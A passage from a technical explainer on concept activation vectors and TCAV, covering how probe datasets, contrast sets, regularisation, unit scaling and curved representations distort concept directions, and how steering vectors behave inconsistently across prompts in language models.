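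One recommended check is to compute the cosines between the vectors for related concepts and compare them with what one would expect. In a network trained on ImageNet, for example, the vector for "sidewalk" was unusually close to the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures turned out to show a path or road. A positive score for one concept may therefore belong to another concept entangled with it.

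### One network, two collections of pictures

Most users take their examples from an existing collection with concept labels, often called a probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the pictures. The vectors separated the concepts well in both datasets, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

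Other methods also gave different explanations when the concept dataset changed. A linear model that predicts the network's output from concept labels explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when fitted on ADE20k, but by plaything and road when fitted on Pascal. NetDissect, which labels individual neurons with concepts, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels on the two datasets. It labeled one neuron "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

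Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different make-up of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. For the CAVs, this explanation needs a control, because changing only the random pictures can produce very different vectors. A low cosine between CAVs from different collections may therefore be largely sampling error. Comparing CAVs from two halves of ADE20k would show how much sampling error to expect. The linear model's explanations are better evidence that the collection matters, since the objects in them differ between collections.

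One recommendation is to use a probe dataset whose distribution resembles the network's training data. This avoids unfamiliar pictures, on which the network's activations may be unusual, but it also preserves the correlations in the training data. If stripes nearly always occurred on grass during training, a matching probe dataset will also have few pictures of stripes without grass.

### When the concept is harder to recognise than the class

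Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the bathtub and infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's features. They scored both concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one is. The median score was 37.5% for the scene classes and 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal.

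They then examined ten scene classes using a method called IBD, which writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concept vectors. All ten had at least one concept among their top five that was harder to recognise than the class. For two of them, all five were harder:

| Class | Score of the class | Scores of the five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
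| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule is too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable prediction. Their results still suggest a serious risk for TCAV, although they didn't measure its effect on TCAV scores. Most pictures of bathtubs also show bathrooms, so the unwanted attribute shared by the "bathtub" examples can be the class "bathroom" itself. The CAV then has a large component along whatever the network uses to recognise bathrooms, and the score for "bathtub" will be high even if bathtubs contribute nothing to the prediction. Including pictures of bathtubs in showrooms and gardens, or using bathrooms without bathtubs as the contrast set, would reduce this component.

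### What the contrast set asks

A relative CAV replaces the random pictures with examples of other concepts, so features that are equally common on both sides cancel. For example, if striped pictures are compared with dotted and meshed ones, and all of them are close-ups of textures, then "close-up" and "texture" cancel. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

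The contrast set also changes what a CAV measures. An ordinary CAV for stripes tests whether more stripes would raise the logit, while a relative one tests whether replacing dots or mesh with stripes would raise it. Before scaling, the relative sensitivity for two concepts is the difference between their separate sensitivities. If stripes lower the logit at a rate of 1 and dots lower it at a rate of 3, the relative sensitivity for stripes is +2, even though stripes count against the class. Swapping the two sets reverses every sign, so the scores for stripes against dots and dots against stripes add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), and one concept will look important whenever the other looks unimportant.

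Using relative CAVs, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". Relative CAVs compare a concept with its contrast concepts, so this result doesn't show that increasing "female" alone would raise the "apron" logit.

A badly chosen contrast set can make a CAV represent the wrong concept, even when the concept examples are carefully chosen. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random pictures as the contrast, the CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%, but opposite concepts now often had the most similar vectors. The vector for "regular vessels" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vessels",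 and zero or negative similarity with all the others.

They attribute this to the shared contrast set. Both vectors run from "no vessels" to "vessels", and this common step can outweigh the difference between regular and irregular. The TCAV scores looked reasonable, with high values for irregular signs in the malignant class, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither contrast set gave meaningful scores for the medical concepts. Subtracting "regular" from "irregular" directly would cancel the common step and test whether irregularity matters.

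### Mixed by the examples or by the network

Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched it. The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", those showing women in neckties ranked highest. Kim and colleagues suggest that this kind of sorting can reveal biases in the images used to train a CAV.

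A concept vector trained on photographs of CEOs can pick up a bias in those photographs, but it doesn't show whether the network shares that bias. Suits are more common in photographs of CEOs than in random photographs, so the difference between the two sets' mean activations contains a component for suits even if the network represents suits and people separately. The network may also have merged the two, and finding out would require photographs of CEOs in casual clothes and of other people in suits. For a concept like "CEO", little may be left after removing the suit and the office, since a job title has no appearance of its own.

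The distinction matters because an entangled CAV can be an accurate report. For example, two networks might process images of red and green triangles and squares. In the first, changing green to red shifts the activation by (1, 0), and changing a square to a triangle shifts it by (0, 1). In the second, the shifts are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the later layers receive nearly the same change whether the colour or the shape changes.

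Suppose the concept sets for "red" and "triangle" both contain only red triangles, and the contrast set contains only green squares. In balanced sets, half the "red" examples would be triangles and half squares, with the same mix of shapes in the contrast set. Half the "triangle" examples would be red and half green, with the same mix of colors in the contrast set.

| | Cosine of "red" and "triangle", confounded sets | Cosine, balanced sets |
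|---|---|---|
| Network that separates them | 1 | 0 |
| Network that merges them | 1 | 0.96 |

Confounded example sets do not distinguish the two networks. If the cosine between the two concepts' CAVs stays high with balanced sets, that is evidence that the network merges the concepts. Sampling error lowers every cosine, so the comparison should be with the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept. In the network that merges the concepts, a high score for red in the class "striped triangles" would be correct, because painting an object red would raise the logit, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network distinguishes red from triangles.

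Balancing requires labels for the unwanted attribute, so it only works for confounders that the user has thought of. Paired examples avoid this limit. The user takes a picture, changes only the concept, for instance by recolouring one object, and subtracts the original picture's activations from the edited one's. Everything else stays the same in both pictures, including attributes that nobody has listed. Pairs also remove much of the sampling error, because differences between unrelated pictures no longer enter the vector. However, the edit can leave traces such as blurred edges, which then become an attribute of the concept set. Making a similar edit to the other picture in each pair, without changing the concept, helps to cancel these traces.

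In the melanoma network, the CAV for "dark borders" depended mainly on the top of the picture, which may have been due to where the borders happened to lie in the examples. Nicolson and colleagues flipped the pictures at random to balance the positions. The classifier became more accurate, but the CAV remained lopsided in most layers, so they concluded that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically.

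### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, propose a remedy that needs no new pictures. They worked with CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, where CAVs for attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", point in similar directions. Their method fits all the vectors together and adds a penalty for every pair that isn't perpendicular. If the rows of a matrix *C* are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, and *I* is the identity matrix, the quantity to minimise is

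Loss = usual fitting error + α‖*CCᵀ* − *I*‖²

The entries of *CCᵀ* are the cosines between the vectors, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With moderate values of α, the vectors became almost perpendicular and separated the concepts about as well as before on average, although accuracy fell for some attributes, such as "young". With very large values, accuracy fell sharply.

In a controlled test, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to recognise blond hair would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. Because the box appeared more often with a timestamp, the ordinary timestamp vector also partly represented the box. When they removed that vector's direction from the activations, the network became slightly more accurate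 on pictures with misleading timestamps but much less accurate on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular version worked well on both kinds of picture.

This is good evidence that the penalty can correct for confounded examples when the network represents the concepts separately. But the penalty reduces all similarity between vectors, including similarity that comes from the network itself. In the network that merges red and triangle, it would push two directions with a true cosine of 0.96 towards a right angle, so at least one of the vectors would no longer describe how the network represents its concept.

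## Why the best separating direction is not the concept's direction

Even with unlimited, correctly labelled pictures and every other attribute balanced between the two sets, a linear classifier can return a vector that points well away from the concept. Its weights separate the sets partly by cancelling variation unrelated to the concept. For example, a unit that never responds to stripes may get a large weight because it helps remove noise from a unit that does.

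Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on readings from many electrodes or a scanner to tell which of two tasks a person is performing. They often take a large weight as a sign that the corresponding brain region is involved in the task. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong area.

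Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. When the signal appears, only the first channel changes, so the signal's direction is (1, 0).

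Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. A filter extracts a signal from the data, while a pattern describes how the signal appears in the data. A CAV from a linear classifier is a filter. But TCAV is meant to show how the logit would respond if the activation moved as it does when the concept is present, and that movement follows the pattern.

### Deriving the filter and the pattern

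Let Δμ be the mean activation of the concept set minus that of the random set. Suppose each set's activations have the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how strongly pairs of units rise and fall together.

A classifier with weights *w* gives an activation *a* the score *w* · *a*. The mean scores of the two sets differ by *w* · Δμ, and the scores within each set have variance *wᵀ*Σ*w*. The sets are easiest to tell apart when the gap is large compared with the spread, so the ideal *w* maximises

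(*w* · Δμ)² / (*wᵀ*Σ*w*)

Doubling *w* doesn't change this ratio, so we can fix the gap at 1 and look for the *w* with the smallest variance. At that point the gradient of the variance, 2Σ*w*, must be a multiple of the gradient of the gap, which is Δμ. Otherwise a small change to *w* could reduce the variance without changing the gap. So Σ*w* is proportional to Δμ, and

Filter direction: *w* ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

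This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a study of language models, that no other score separates the sets better if the activations are Gaussian.

Multiplying the filter by Σ undoes the inverse and recovers the pattern:

Pattern direction: Σ*w* ∝ ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

The covariance of all the examples pooled together, Σₓ, gives the same direction. If a share π of the examples shows the concept, pooling adds π(1 − π)ΔμΔμ*ᵀ* to Σ, and for *w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ

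Σₓ*w* = [1 + π(1 − π)Δμ*ᵀ*Σ⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The expression in brackets is a positive number, so it changes only the length.

Haufe and colleagues prove a more general result for any set of linear filters. If *W* holds the filters in its columns and Σₛ is the covariance of their outputs, the patterns are the columns of Σₓ*W*Σₛ⁻¹. This assumes that the part of the data the outputs don't explain is uncorrelated with them. For a single CAV, the formula reduces to each unit's covariance with the classifier's score, divided by the score's variance.

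A user can therefore convert an existing CAV without retraining by scoring every example and computing how each unit varies with the score. This calculation doesn't need the full covariance matrix, which would have about ten billion entries for a ResNet50 layer with 100,352 units. Neuroscientists still use the conversion. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to support vector machines trained on brain scans.

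The converted pattern depends on the classifier's score, so if noise remains in the score, units that carry the noise will show up in the pattern. When the user has the labels, subtracting the two class means is simpler and avoids this problem.

### An example in which the TCAV score flips

Take a layer with two units. Stripes raise the first unit by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so Δμ = (1, 0). Both units also respond to the brightness of the picture, which gives each of them a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The inverse of Σ is

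Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Multiplying by Δμ picks out the first column, so the filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the concept. The negative weight makes sense for a classifier. If the second unit is high, the picture is probably bright, and some of the first unit's activity is due to brightness and should be subtracted.

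If the activations are Gaussian and the sets are of equal size, the filter classifies 80% of new pictures correctly and the pattern classifies 69% correctly. A user who picked the more accurate CAV would therefore pick the filter, which points in the wrong direction.

Now let the downstream network be linear, with gradient (1, 2) for every input. The sensitivities before scaling are

Along the pattern: 1 · 1 + 2 · 0 = 1

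Along the filter: 1 · 1 + 2 · (−0.8) = −0.6

The TCAV score is 1 with the pattern and 0 with the filter. The score of 1 is correct because adding stripes to a picture raises the first unit by 1 and the logit by 1. The filter gives the wrong score because a step along it also lowers the second unit, which adding stripes doesn't do, and the network responds strongly to that unit. Collecting more pictures cannot correct the error because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

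The sign doesn't always flip. For a gradient (*g*₁, *g*₂) with *g*₁ positive, the filter gives *g*₁ − 0.8*g*₂, which is negative only if *g*₂ is more than 1.25 times *g*₁. The two directions coincide when the noise is equally strong in every direction, or more generally when Δμ lies along one of the principal axes of the noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained similar TCAV results from support vector machines and from differences of means, which suggests that many rankings don't depend on the choice of method.

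### A penalty on the weights only helps partly

Most classifiers used for CAVs include a penalty that discourages long weight vectors. Sadeghi and Becker, who find that steering a model works best nearer the mean difference than probing does, describe the effect with a family of directions:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is the filter, and as λ grows its direction approaches that of the mean difference. In the two-unit example, different values of λ give the following directions, scaled so that the first entry is 1.

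| λ | Direction | Angle from the concept | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −0.16) | 9° | 0.68 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 |

The sign of the sensitivity depends on λ, which users normally leave at its default or tune for accuracy. Support vector machines and logistic regression don't fit this family exactly, but their penalties cause a similar problem.

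When a layer has more units than the user has examples, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, so λ cannot be zero. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ shrinks, the direction approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every direction in which the training examples vary around their set's mean. With 60 pictures in each set, those variations span at most 118 dimensions. The classifier discards any part of the concept that lies in those dimensions and keeps the rest, so it gives all the training pictures in a set the same score.

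Haufe and colleagues tested penalties in simulations with 64 channels arranged in a grid. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise, and the two main components overlapped in one corner. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared the weights of logistic regression with the true pattern. The average correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, and 0.76 with one that favours short vectors. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three classifiers.

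In these simulations, the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that a statistical test would have found them significant. A sparse filter also doesn't imply a sparse pattern, because a few channels may be enough to extract a signal that appears in many.

### The scale of the units

A filter also depends on the scale of the network's activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) proves this for logistic regression without a penalty. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten divides its fitted weight by ten but multiplies its entry in the mean difference by ten.

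This matters because many networks can store the same information on different scales. If a layer uses the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, one can multiply a unit's output by ten and divide the next layer's weights on it by ten without changing any prediction. Suppose that a concept shifts two units by (1, 1), that the noise is equal in all directions, and that the gradient is (1, −0.5). The filter and the pattern are then both (1, 1), and the sensitivity is 0.5. Rescaling the first unit has these effects:

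| | Original network | First unit ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Filter | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Sensitivity along the pattern | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity along the filter | 0.5 | −0.49 |

The two networks give the same output for every picture, so a faithful explanation should give the same sign for both. The pattern gives the same sign because the change in its direction cancels the change in the gradient, as it would under any invertible linear transformation of the layer. A filter changes in the same way as the gradient, so the two changes don't cancel and the sign can differ between the networks.

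Users can reduce the problem by putting all units on a common scale before fitting the classifier. Pahde and colleagues found that this brought filters closer to the true concept direction in the last convolutional layer of the image network VGG16, but patterns were still closer. Rescaling each unit separately doesn't remove the correlations between units, which were enough to flip the score in the example with stripes and brightness.

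### Pattern CAVs in trained networks

A classifier predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression and predict the activation from the label. For a label *t*, they look for a vector *h* and an offset *b* such that, as nearly as possible in the sense of least squares,

*a* = *t h* + *b*

The pattern CAV is the vector of slopes from regressing each unit's activation on the label. Each slope is the covariance of the activation with the label divided by the label's variance. If the label is 1 for concept pictures and 0 for the others, the best line passes through the mean activations of the two groups, so the slope is the difference between them. The pattern CAV has the same direction as FastCAV, but writing it as a regression lets users add prior knowledge, for example through a penalty that favours a few active units.

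To measure how far a CAV is from the truth, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three datasets:

- They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs.
- They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a dataset for estimating children's bone age.
- They generated ten classes of cartoon birds with the FunnyBirds software, defining each class by a single part, such as a particular beak or wing, and choosing the other parts at random.

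They then produced each test picture with and without the concept and subtracted one activation from the other. The difference is the true direction for that picture, and they measured its cosine similarity to the CAV. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, pattern CAVs had a higher average cosine similarity to these directions than CAVs from support vector machines did.

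This comparison favours the pattern by construction, because if the two sets differ only in the concept, the difference of their means estimates the average paired difference. The experiment is still informative, because noise in a trained network could have been so even across directions that the filter was just as good, or sampling error could have made the pattern inaccurate. In further tests, pattern CAVs held up better when the concept set was smaller or contained wrong labels.

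The support vector machines separated pictures with and without the concept better than the pattern CAVs did, as the derivation predicts. A filter is therefore the better choice for detecting a concept. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which score an input on several concepts and predict the class from those scores.

### The effect on TCAV scores

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Pahde and colleagues begin with a two-dimensional linear model whose output does not depend on the concept. Its gradient is (1, −1) and the concept direction is (1, 1), so the correct sensitivity is zero. They then add a distractor and vary its angle. The sensitivity along the pattern is zero at every angle, but the sensitivity along the filter varies and is wrong at most angles.

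Pahde and colleagues tested the opposite case with the FunnyBirds networks, where the concept must matter because nothing else identifies the class. For each class, they computed the TCAV score of the defining part and measured its distance from 0.5. With pattern CAVs, the average distance over the ten classes was 0.5, the maximum possible, in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier also reached the maximum in ResNet18 but fell short in the other two networks.

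This measure does not distinguish right signs from wrong ones, since scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5. A CAV that gave the wrong sign for every bird, as the filter did for stripes, would get the best possible score. Maps of where the sensitivity comes from help rule this out for the pattern CAVs, which had positive sensitivity on the defining part in the examples that Pahde and colleagues show. With a support vector machine in VGG16, negative values elsewhere in the picture outweighed the positive ones on some wings, so the total had the wrong sign.

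### Removing a shortcut

A network that recognises melanoma by timestamps relies on a shortcut, and trying to remove that shortcut gives a more independent test of a CAV. Pahde and colleagues trained each network for ten more epochs with an added penalty on the squared sensitivity along the CAV, (∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*)². This should stop the network from responding to the timestamp if the CAV has the right direction, but with the wrong direction the penalty can fall to zero while the shortcut remains. With the filter (1, −0.8) from the example, a gradient of (0.8, 1) gives a penalty of zero, but adding the concept raises the logit by 0.8.

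They measured success by inserting the planted concept into every test picture and recording the accuracy, which doesn't depend on any definition of the true direction.

| Network and shortcut | Before correction | Support vector machine | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
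| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

Pattern CAVs did better in five of the six cases, by a wide margin for timestamps in VGG16, where the share of the prediction that a separate attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern CAV and to 55% with the support vector machine. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the exception, brightness in ResNet18, may be due to useful signals correlated with the brightness direction.

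The correction sometimes reduced accuracy on pictures without the shortcut. With the pattern CAV, ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin pictures fell from 84% to 76%. With the support vector machine, VGG16's accuracy on clean X-rays fell from 78% to 69%, while the pattern CAV left it at 78%.

Results for artefacts that occur naturally in ISIC2019 were less clear. When all the test pictures contained rulers, VGG16's accuracy rose from 72% to 79% with the pattern CAV and to 74% with the support vector machine. For plasters, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 82% to 79% with the pattern CAV and did not change with the support vector machine. These tests are less reliable because an automatic method had to cut the artefacts out of some pictures and paste them into others.

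### What the mean difference still gets wrong

A pattern CAV is a difference of means, so confounded example sets still distort it. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for brain processes that are active at the same time.

A filter can be closer to the concept than the pattern is when the examples are confounded. Suppose stripes shift the first unit by 1, grass shifts the second unit by 1, and grass appears in 60% of the concept pictures and 10% of the random ones. The pattern is (1, 0.5), about 27 degrees from stripes. If each unit also has a noise variance of 0.1, grass adds 0.165, on average, to the second unit's variance within each set. The filter divides each entry of the pattern by that unit's variance, which gives (1, 0.19) after scaling, or about 11 degrees from stripes. Because some concept pictures have no grass, the classifier can learn that grass is an unreliable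 sign of stripes. Balancing the sets is still the better remedy, but switching to a pattern CAV without balancing them may make this error worse.

The mean difference is also sensitive to units that vary a lot. Suppose a unit is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 10. With 30 concept pictures and 1000 random ones, its two means will typically differ by about 1.9 through chance alone, which is more than the shift of 1 that stripes cause in their own unit. A filter would give such a unit very little weight. Haufe and colleagues warn that large artefacts in brain recordings can dominate the covariance if they have even a slight correlation with the task. A pattern CAV therefore needs enough concept pictures to average out the noise that a filter would suppress.

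Finally, the regression assumes that activations change linearly with the label, which can be badly wrong for a concept that comes in degrees. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for pale red, 0 for medium red and 1 for deep red, and the three shades are equally common and evenly spaced. The unit's covariance with redness is then zero, so the pattern CAV leaves it out even though it responds to the concept. With only two labels, the line always passes through the mean activation for each label, so we can't tell from that fit whether the concept shifts every picture's activation in the same way.

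## Why a concept's direction changes with the input and the layer

Every fitting method returns a single vector, and TCAV users rely on it for more than telling the two sets apart. They make three assumptions that are easy to confuse:

- Linear separability: a flat boundary divides activations with the concept from activations without it.
- Constant direction: a step along one fixed vector strengthens the concept from any starting activation.
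- Layer consistency: the concept's CAVs in two different layers describe the same change to the network.

The classifier's accuracy shows only whether the concept is linearly separable, but the sensitivities also depend on the concept's direction staying the same from input to input. Consistency across layers matters because users compute a score in one layer and then draw conclusions about the whole network.

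### A concept with no overall direction

Suppose one unit's activation, *a*₁, is 1 when the left half of a picture is light and −1 when it is dark, and a second unit's activation, *a*₂, does the same for the right half. The strength of the concept "both halves match" is *g* = *a*₁ · *a*₂, which is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

| Activation | Concept | Direction in which *g* rises fastest |
|---|---|---|
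| (1, 1) | present | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | present | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | absent | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | absent | (1, −1) |

The last column is the gradient of *g*, (*a*₂, *a*₁). If all four activations are equally common, the two with the concept average to (0, 0), and so do the two without it. The difference of means is therefore zero, and there is no CAV. With a limited number of examples, sampling error would still produce some vector, and TCAV would compute scores along it as usual.

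No other vector works either, because any small step that strengthens the concept in one picture weakens it in the other. A step along (*v*₁, *v*₂) changes *g* at the rate *v*₁ + *v*₂ from (1, 1) and −(*v*₁ + *v*₂) from (−1, −1).

The classifier's low accuracy is some warning here, because a flat boundary can put at most three of the four activations on the correct side. But the CAVs for medical signs in the melanoma network were no more accurate than that, so a user may not recognize such accuracy as a warning.

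### Why people expect straight directions

The usual reason for trusting a single vector is the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) distinguishes the weak version, that networks represent some features approximately as directions, from the strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way.

The weak version has good support. Researchers have repeatedly found single vectors in language models for sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests, and adding these vectors to the activations changes the models' behaviour as expected. The networks' design also makes straight directions plausible. Much of the computation multiplies activations by matrices, which distorts a direction very little. Many language models also rescale their activations between layers, which may favour storing information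 in an activation's direction rather than its length.

The way a classifier computes its output also favors linear separability in later layers. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last activations, so in an accurate network, weighted sums of those activations must be able to tell the classes apart. The Elements pictures have a class for every combination of two or three properties, so, as Nicolson and colleagues point out, an accurate network must make the properties linearly separable before its final layer. In both the Elements network and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they found that CAV classifiers tended to become more accurate in later layers.

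Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, the main type of language model today. The counterexamples include small networks in which moving along an axis leads from one class to another instead of making a feature stronger, and features that lie along curves.

### Separable concepts can still change direction

A straight line can perfectly separate examples of a concept from the rest even when the concept's direction changes along a curve. Suppose a network represents temperature by a point on a semicircle, (−cos θ, sin θ), where θ runs from 0° for the coldest pictures to 180° for the hottest. The examples are spread evenly along the semicircle, and "hot" means θ above 90°. The boundary *a*₁ = 0 separates hot from cold without error, and the difference of means points along (1, 0).

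An actual increase in temperature moves the activation along the semicircle, in the direction (sin θ, cos θ). Let the logit be *a*₁ + *a*₂, so its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere.

| θ | Direction of rising temperature | Correct sensitivity | Sensitivity along the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.37 | 1 |
| 90° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 150° | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.37 | 1 |

Above 135°, more heat lowers the logit, but the CAV gives a positive sensitivity for every picture. If all the pictures in a class are above 135°, the TCAV score is 1 when it should be 0. None of the earlier checks would reveal the error, because the classifier is perfect, the sets are balanced and the logit is linear.

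Language models contain such curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied concepts such as temperature and colour in short texts and found that the activations often formed curves. The models' answers changed smoothly as the activations moved along these curves, so the curves affect the output. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a language model that breaks text into lines of fixed width represents its character count on a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions.

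Other concepts have several dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) lists earlier findings of flat layouts for places and colours, and of one-dimensional shapes for months and historical years. Even in a flat layout, some concepts have no constant direction. If a model stores cities as on a map, "further north" is always the same direction, but "in France" isn't, because France is north of Spain and west of Germany.

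Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a concept they could set exactly, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, long lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution, varying the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and keeping the standard deviation at 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model's activations followed a smooth, strongly bent curve, but a linear classifier could still identify which of the nine means a list had, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last.

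They also found that a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became worse at telling neighbouring means apart further along the curve, and took this as a sign of curvature. This is weak evidence on its own. Even if the activations lay on a straight line, a probe with its threshold between 300 and 350 would put both 400 and 450 on the high side and do no better than guessing at telling them apart.

Sarfati and colleagues' intervention is more convincing. They subtracted the average activation for a mean of 300 from the one for 700 and added part of the difference to activations for 300, aiming for a mean of 500. If the direction were constant, this should have shifted the model's predictions without widening their spread. Instead, by the time the predictions centred on 500, their spread was much too large. The temperature example shows why. The midpoint between the coldest and hottest activations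 is (0, 0), but a medium temperature is at (0, 1). When they moved the activations along a curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, the predictions kept nearly the right spread.

The direction for the mean also depended on the standard deviation. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for changes in the mean and another for changes in the standard deviation. They added the two shifts to predict the activations when both changed, but the predictions didn't match the actual average activations. The earlier calculations with stripes and grass assumed that each attribute adds the same vector whatever else the picture contains, and that assumption fails here. All of these experiments used lists of numbers, so they don't show how common the problem is for concepts in ordinary text or pictures.

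*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that the surface containing a language model's activations curves very little, with curvature of the order of 10⁻⁵ in all layers. A linear approximation should therefore work well close to any activation. This supports TCAV's derivative, which concerns a tiny step, but gives less support to the CAV, which comes from comparing examples that may be far apart. Slight curvature can add up over long distances, just as "up" in London and "up" in Sydney are very different directions even though the Earth's surface is nearly flat around each city.

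### When a single steering vector is unreliable

A steering vector is a concept vector that the user adds to a language model's activations while it runs, to make a behaviour more likely. The user adds the same vector for every prompt, so steering is a practical test of whether one direction works across prompts.

Braun ran this test on 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each behaviour had its own multiple-choice questions. For 250 of these questions, Braun appended the answer that matched the behaviour, recorded the activations in layer 13 of the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat, did the same with the other answer, and subtracted the second activations from the first. The steering vector was the average of the 250 differences. Braun then added it to the activations for 500 new questions and measured whether the logit of the matching answer rose relative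 to that of the other answer.

On average the vector pushed the answer the right way, but for about a third of the questions it pushed the answer the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. In TCAV's terms, the concept and the class are the same here, because strengthening the behaviour should favour the answer that shows it, so the correct score is 1. The actual scores, measured with a full step instead of a derivative, ranged from 0.5 to 0.97.

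A shortage of examples cannot explain most of this variation, because more pairs would give nearly the same vector. For most behaviours, vectors fitted to 150 random pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector fitted to all 500 available pairs, although drawing the 150 pairs from those 500 raises the similarity somewhat.

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours were hard to steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The second is how well the two sets separate along the line through their means, which Braun calculated as the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation along that line. Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of both had statistically significant correlations with larger effects and fewer questions pushed the wrong way.

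The lengths of the vectors show how much the differences disagree. Suppose that all the differences have length *L* and that *s* is their average. Then

average cosine between the differences and *s* = |*s*| / *L*

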